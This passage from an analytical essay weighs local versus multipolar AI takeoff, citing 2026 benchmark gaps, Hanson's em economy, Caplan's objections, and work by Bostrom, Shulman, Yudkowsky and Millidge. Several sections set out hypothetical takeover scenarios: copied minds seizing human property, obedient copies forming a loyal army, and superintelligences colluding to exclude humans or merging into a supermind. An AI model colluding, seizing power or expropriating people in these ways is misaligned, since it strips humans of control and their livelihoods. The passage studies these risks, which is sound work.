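Chinese developers are further behind, but it is hard to say by how much. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader on the new index. It was the best open-weight model, a type that anyone can download and run, although Moonshot had not yet released it for download. The best models that people could already download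 were 26 points behind.

The open-weight gap had been only 3 points on the previous version of the index. Artificial Analysis had since replaced several tests, and 60% of the new index uses private questions or answers. Followers may have tuned their models to the old public tests, or their models may be weaker at the harder tasks that the firm added. The gap is much smaller in ordinary use. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, put the best Chinese model 39 points behind Google's in mid-November on Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers. Under Arena's Elo-style scoring, Google's model would win about 56% of votes between the two, leaving ties aside. The harder tests are the better guide to a takeoff, because AI research is hard.

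Public rankings also leave out models that companies have not released. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place while only selected users could try it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an internal OpenAI model on OpenAI's own measure. Outsiders cannot tell how that model compares with any internal models at Anthropic and Google.

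### Faster progress inside the companies

OpenAI's measure is pretraining loss, which tracks how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before later training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November. This showed competitors where OpenAI stood, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

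The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by the AI evaluator METR, fits trend lines to this record, leaving out the internal model. On the paper's logarithmic scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

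A local takeoff might begin with one company's progress speeding up as AI does more of its research. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies coding agents have made individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive.

But OpenAI may just have been making up for lost time. Mowshowitz points out that its pretraining had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The commenter offers this as a default hypothesis.

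Pretraining loss is also only part of what makes a model capable, so a sevenfold speedup in loss does not mean a sevenfold speedup in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. Two broader capability indices show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of a later METR note. METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch is that models differ in how well they use long outputs.

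An analysis of each company's progress fits Hanson's view better. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. OpenAI then led for a while. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and it overtook OpenAI. Each company sped up once, though someone watching only the leader might think that progress had sped up twice. The blogger suspects that the same technique reached Anthropic later. If so, it gave OpenAI an advantage for about a year before spreading, and a lead of that length is well within Bostrom's range.

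Anthropic has since published its own loss curve, which also falls over time (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). It is hard to tell from the two curves which company is ahead, because companies train on different data and split text into different units.

### Why a close race does not settle the argument

Yudkowsky also expects several projects to be close together before a takeoff, so the close race of 2026 does not refute him. His comparison with a nuclear chain reaction helps explain why. If each neutron leads to 0.9994 more on average, the reaction dies out, but only after one neutron has led to a total of about 1,700. At 0.999, the total is 1,000. Both reactions greatly multiply the neutrons supplied to them, but neither can sustain itself. Several AI companies could be in a similar position, with AI multiplying their researchers' work but not replacing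 it. We could then infer little from their record so far about what happens when one of them crosses the threshold to self-sustaining progress.

Hanson also expected a close race, so the race is not evidence for Yudkowsky either. But the record does weaken Yudkowsky's original explanation for a local takeoff. Incompatible designs have not kept improvements inside one project, and the best AI has needed far more computing power than a desktop computer has. A leader would now have to pull away for some other reason, such as better secrecy, more computing power, or progress too fast for anyone to copy in time.

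Hanson's evidence is similarly limited, because followers caught up over months or years when people still did much of the research. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing to them, could come as early as 2027. If one company makes them first, the time its rivals need to match it would be a better test than another year of close benchmark scores.

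## Models of a world with many AIs, and whether it would last

If rivals keep up with the leader, many AIs will share the world. Hanson's *The Age of Em* is the most detailed description of such a world. He uses ordinary economics to predict what would happen if ems (emulations of human brains) were the first machines able to replace human workers. He also assumes that firms compete under light regulation and that nobody can yet take an em's mind apart and recombine the pieces.

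### The em economy

To make an em, engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, model how each type of cell responds to its inputs, and run the result on a powerful computer. A human worker takes decades to raise and train, but Hanson (2012) points out in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* that a firm could train one em and copy it millions of times. Factories can already make machines quickly, but the shortage of people to work with them limits growth. Copying ems would remove that limit. It would also push wages down, because firms would keep making copies as long as a copy earned more than it cost to run.

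Suppose an em costs $1,000 a year to run and earns $50,000, and that wages halve whenever the workforce doubles. Wages would fall to the running cost after log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings, which would take less than half a year at one doubling a month. If each doubling cut wages by only 20%, it would take about 17.5 doublings. A human who needed $20,000 a year could no longer live on wages after about 1.3 doublings in the first case and 4.1 in the second. Cheaper computers would also lower the running cost, and wages would then fall further.

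Hanson's working estimate is that the em economy doubles every month, compared with about every 15 years today. He notes that factories can already make machines equal to their own mass in one to three months. Farming and then industry each sped up growth more than fiftyfold, and he calculates that another such jump would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.

Most ems might be copies of about 300 unusually productive people. Copies of the same person would form clans, which could share legal responsibility and act together in politics. Ems could also run at different speeds, which would make large organizations easier to manage. In a firm of 341 people where every boss has four subordinates, one em running 21 times as fast could replace the top 21 bosses and remove the need for meetings among them. Hanson expects larger firms and greater inequality as a result. By his rough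 projection, the richest individual would own 3% of the world's wealth, up from 0.02% in 2012 but still far from enough to be a singleton.

Humans would earn almost nothing from work but could live on property and shares. If investments kept pace with an economy that doubled monthly, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. Hanson hopes ems would leave this wealth alone for the same reason that workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings. Doing so would threaten the laws and institutions everyone else relies on.

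Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two on the calendar, although a typical em would experience it as thousands of years. He says little about what would follow.

### Caplan's objections

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, listed ten objections to the book on the blog Econlib. He called monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim". He argued that zoning rules, scarce resources and any job that ems did badly would hold growth back, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that similar obstacles had delayed farming and industry without stopping them. He also doubted that regulations would survive everywhere when removing them might let one city or nation dominate the world.

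That answer is a problem for Hanson's wider case. Suppose a country with 2% of the world economy removes the obstacles six months before anyone else and then doubles its output every month. By the time the others start, its economy will have grown 64-fold and be larger than all of theirs combined. Growth that fast could produce a dominant power without any single AI improving itself.

Caplan also thought that firms would copy the most docile, hardworking humans they could find and treat the copies as slaves. If so, he wrote in a follow-up on Econlib, at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong. After Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, Caplan lowered his estimate to 80%. Hanson counted the same verdicts in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* and got 63%. Half of those disagreements were about docility, and without them the figure would have been 31%.

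Hanson argued that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots, and that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. Caplan countered with the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked under threat of execution. Hanson has the better evidence about human workers. But AI developers can train a model to be obedient and test it before copying it, instead of having to find a naturally docile person, so Caplan's prediction fits such AIs better than it fits ems.

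Caplan's objection about expropriation matters most to humans. Many generations of ems would pass in each human year. Caplan calculated that if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within a year would be about 40%. This implies roughly 100 generations a year and a chance of about 64% over two years. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. Caplan was less worried than these figures would warrant, because he expected docile ems to pose no threat.

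### From ems to other AIs

In the book, Hanson still expected ems to come before other human-level AI, and put them about a century away. In a review on Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander objected that engineers rarely copy biology, since cars don't imitate muscles and the Wright brothers' first plane didn't flap its wings. Alexander was probably right about the order, because the leading AIs today are trained neural networks and nobody has emulated a human brain.

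Much of Hanson's economics would still apply if the AIs were not ems. In his 2012 talk, he separated what requires ems from what follows from any machine that can be copied and can replace human workers. Fast growth, falling wages and humans living on capital follow from any such machine, while clans, friendships and human personalities require ems. His hope for human retirees also depends partly on ems, because he expected them to keep social ties with humans. Other AIs might share our courts and banks without having such ties.

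The prediction about wages also holds only if AI replaces human work completely. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, expects machines to keep complementing people. Those who worked well with machines would become very rich and pay others to be motivational coaches, therapists or personal servants. Katja Grace answers that once a machine can do everything a person can, it is hard to see why anyone would pay the person more than the machine costs to run. The coaches, therapists and servants would keep their jobs only if customers preferred a human even when a machine could do the work just as well.

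### Horses, copies and unconscious workers

Bostrom discusses many of the same topics in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, but he is gloomier. He compares human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s as tractors and cars replaced them. Unlike horses, humans can own capital, which would receive nearly all income once machines did the work. Even people who started with nothing could become rich if governments or wealthy donors gave them a small portion of it.

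Population growth could undo this. If every new mind had a claim on a common fund, those who made the most copies would collect the most money. Suppose ten billion people share a fund equally, and the law counts each copy of an AI as a person. Someone who made ten billion copies would control half the payments. Votes would raise the same problem. Expanding into space would not help for long, because the volume that colonists can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while a population can grow exponentially. Bostrom notes that a society could avoid this problem by requiring anyone who has a child or creates a copy to provide for it out of their own resources. But somebody would have to enforce the rule everywhere.

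Bostrom also worries that the economy could become immensely productive with nobody there to enjoy it. Firms might find it cheaper to buy separate modules for planning, calculation or negotiation than to employ whole minds, and the modules might not be conscious. Alexander similarly imagines a battery company in which robots replace the workers, algorithms replace the inventor and the chief executive, and banks replace the shareholders. The company ends up making batteries only for trucks that supply other automated companies.

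In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson said he was surprised that an economist like Caplan shared such a dark view of competition. Hanson's main defense is that creative, motivated workers have been the most productive. This is good evidence about people and reasonable evidence about ems that nobody has altered much, but weak evidence about minds that firms could edit freely. Alexander points out that an employer might give ems a permanent dose of simulated stimulants, or control the part of the mind that feels reward.

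### Superorganisms

Bostrom describes three routes from a multipolar world to a singleton: a second technological transition, a treaty, and the growth of groups of copies into what he calls superorganisms. For the third, he draws on Carl Shulman's paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010).

Large human organizations waste effort because their members have aims of their own. Shulman considers groups of copied minds whose members care more about the group's goals than their own survival. A copy might then accept deletion when its task was finished, knowing that the other copies would carry on. The group could also test one saved copy thoroughly and repeatedly restart from it, so that members had no time to drift from the original's loyalties. Such groups could outcompete ordinary firms and grow much larger than any company or army can today. They might also keep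 agreements more reliably, since they could create inspectors that both sides trusted.

Shulman had already raised a related problem in the 2008 debate, in comments that Hanson quoted. Humans can keep their wealth in the em economy only if ems are obedient enough to respect it. But if ems are that obedient, a government could fill its forces with loyal copies and use them to create a singleton. Hanson's scenario therefore works only if ems reliably obey the law but nobody can turn them into a loyal army. Laws against building such an army might help, but governments are the most likely to break them.

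### Would superintelligences leave humans out?

Yudkowsky doubts that a balance of power would help humans even if it lasted. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines a world with humans and twenty superintelligences that have different goals. He thinks the twenty would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humans. They could examine one another's code to work out who would keep a promise, but humans could not follow that reasoning and so could not take part. He also thinks agents this intelligent could probably behave as a single agent, which would defeat any plan to play them off against one another.

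In his 2008 exchange of posts with Hanson, Yudkowsky mentioned agreements enforced by inspecting source code as one possible way to avoid a takeover. By 2022 he saw the same ability as a reason to expect that AIs would divide the world among themselves. His argument is about superintelligences able to predict one another very well, and it doesn't show that today's AIs, or somewhat better ones, could do this.

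The argument also assumes that none of the twenty AIs is aligned. If one were, it could bargain for humans. Beren Millidge suggests that evenly matched AIs might agree to share the universe in proportion to their power on Earth. If aligned AIs held a tenth of that power, humans might get the benefit of a tenth of the universe. This supports Yudkowsky's view that people must learn to align one AI before having many can help them. Once they can do that, though, the number and strength of the aligned AIs matter a great deal.

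In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argued that humans should worry less about whether robots share their values than about whether both live under the same laws. If AIs used human courts and property rights to deal with one another, robbing humans could damage a system the AIs needed too. The superintelligences Yudkowsky describes would need courts less because they could check one another's promises directly, so they could exclude humans without making their own agreements less secure. Hanson's argument is most convincing for the early period, while AIs still depend on human institutions. The protection he describes could weaken as AIs find better ways to trust one another.

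### Coalitions and mergers

Millidge also asked in January 2026 whether one AI would gradually outgrow the rest. A larger AI can buy more computers and grow faster, and it would have fewer of the internal conflicts that weaken large human organizations. He compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a player often turns a small early lead into a victory against the computer. Human opponents usually prevent this by forming alliances against the leader. European states did much the same from about the 17th century, and Millidge expects AIs would too.

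The weaker AIs must act before the leader outgrows them combined. If one AI has 40% of the world's power and three others have 20% each, the three can contain the leader together, although none could alone. But if the leader doubles its power every year and the others double theirs every 18 months, the leader will outweigh all three combined after about 21 months. Millidge accepts that extremely fast growth could defeat a coalition, but he expects diminishing returns to slow the leader down. He also sees a later danger in space, where an AI that could block its rivals' probes might claim most of the universe even if it could not defeat them on Earth.

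In a September 2026 essay, Millidge described a different pressure, one that pushes AIs to merge. Human minds can exchange only a few words a second, while AIs could copy themselves easily, share skills directly and perhaps read one another's internal representations. Many AIs might therefore merge into what he calls a "supermind", which could create specialists for every task, much as a body contains specialized cells.

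His starting point is a simple model of selection. An agent's policy π is its rule for choosing actions, and S(π) is how well that policy does in competition. In the long run, the share of agents that follow the policy is proportional to

e^(β S(π))

where β is the strength of selection. As an example, let one policy score 0.1 more than another. When β is 1, it will be about 1.1 times as common. When β is 100, it will be about 22,000 times as common. Under very strong selection, nearly every agent would end up following the best policy, or one of several equally good ones.

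Nature has not ended up with a single species, partly because a species' success changes the conditions in which it competes. A predator that spreads too far runs out of prey, and the surviving prey evolve defenses. Strong selection can preserve variety this way. Millidge thinks it would stop doing so if greater intelligence let an AI do everything its rivals could do with negligible extra resources. He used to expect AIs to become more specialized, but says the success of general models has convincingly proved him wrong.

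Position could still matter more than intelligence. Someone cleverer than the president of the United States could issue the same orders, but nobody would obey. Independent minds might also explore ideas that a single mind would miss, or developers might train AIs to value individuality. Great distances would also keep some minds separate, because signals cannot travel faster than light. But light crosses the solar system in hours, so this limit would not prevent a supermind on Earth.

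The two essays do not contradict each other, since Millidge allows that several superminds might compete. But the second makes the coalitions in the first look less stable, because AIs that communicate well enough to unite against a leader may also be able to merge, or to make a deal with the leader instead.

### Which world would be better

On November 29, 2008, Hanson warned in his post "Total Tech Wars" that people can see competition over any important technology as a fight for survival. If each side believes the other wants total victory, it will refuse to share, spend everything on winning and tolerate no dissent, which makes the belief come true. Hanson wanted AI firms to seek profits under ordinary law and to depend on one another because they expected others to do the same. He argued that anyone who thought AI was different from earlier technologies would need "a damn good additional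 argument".

In a comment, Yudkowsky distinguished three cases. If progress is smooth, nobody wins everything, even if the sides don't share what they know. If it is steeper, sharing prevents one side from dominating. If it contains sudden jumps, one side may be able to take over even after everyone has shared. He said expectations could create a total war only in the second case, and put AI in the third. The industry's record so far looks more like the second, since methods have spread and companies have caught up with one another. If so, Hanson's warning applies to the present race by Yudkowsky's own reasoning.

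Yudkowsky replied more fully the next day in "Singletons Rule OK". He wrote that he found the future without a singleton to be the "obviously abhorrent" one. If many agents could attack one another at any time, they would waste huge resources on defense and race to seize whatever nobody owned yet. An AI indifferent to humans would be a terrible singleton, but he thought there could be others that would not kill people, rule their lives or secretly steer them. Hanson did not reject every possible singleton, but he was wary of the war it might take to create one.

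The race for unowned resources comes from Hanson's work. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he modeled colonists spreading through space, none of whom can travel faster than light. Some stop to build comfortable societies, while others put everything they find into launching the next ships. The second group reaches new territory first, so over time the colonists at the frontier are those who use up resources to keep moving. This is the colonization race on Bostrom's list of problems that a singleton could solve. The model is a strong reason to agree on property rights before anyone leaves, which a treaty might achieve without an all-powerful AI. But the signatories would need a way to enforce it on colonists already light-years away.

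Millidge argues, on the other side, that people may have only one chance to get a singleton's goals right, whereas with many AIs they can learn from failures in the early ones and do better with later ones. He doubts that researchers in 2015 could have designed a method to align GPT-4 without having seen a model like it. A few misaligned AIs might also be containable, as criminals are in most societies, provided that attack is not much easier than defense. But competition could push initially aligned AIs to devote fewer resources to helping humans, because those that devoted none would grow faster.

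In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humans could lose control without any AI attacking them or seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AIs take over those roles, leaders would have less reason to listen to ordinary citizens, and any company or country that held back from using AIs would risk falling behind. Hanson's human retirees would still own their shares, but they would depend for protection of that property on governments that no longer needed them.
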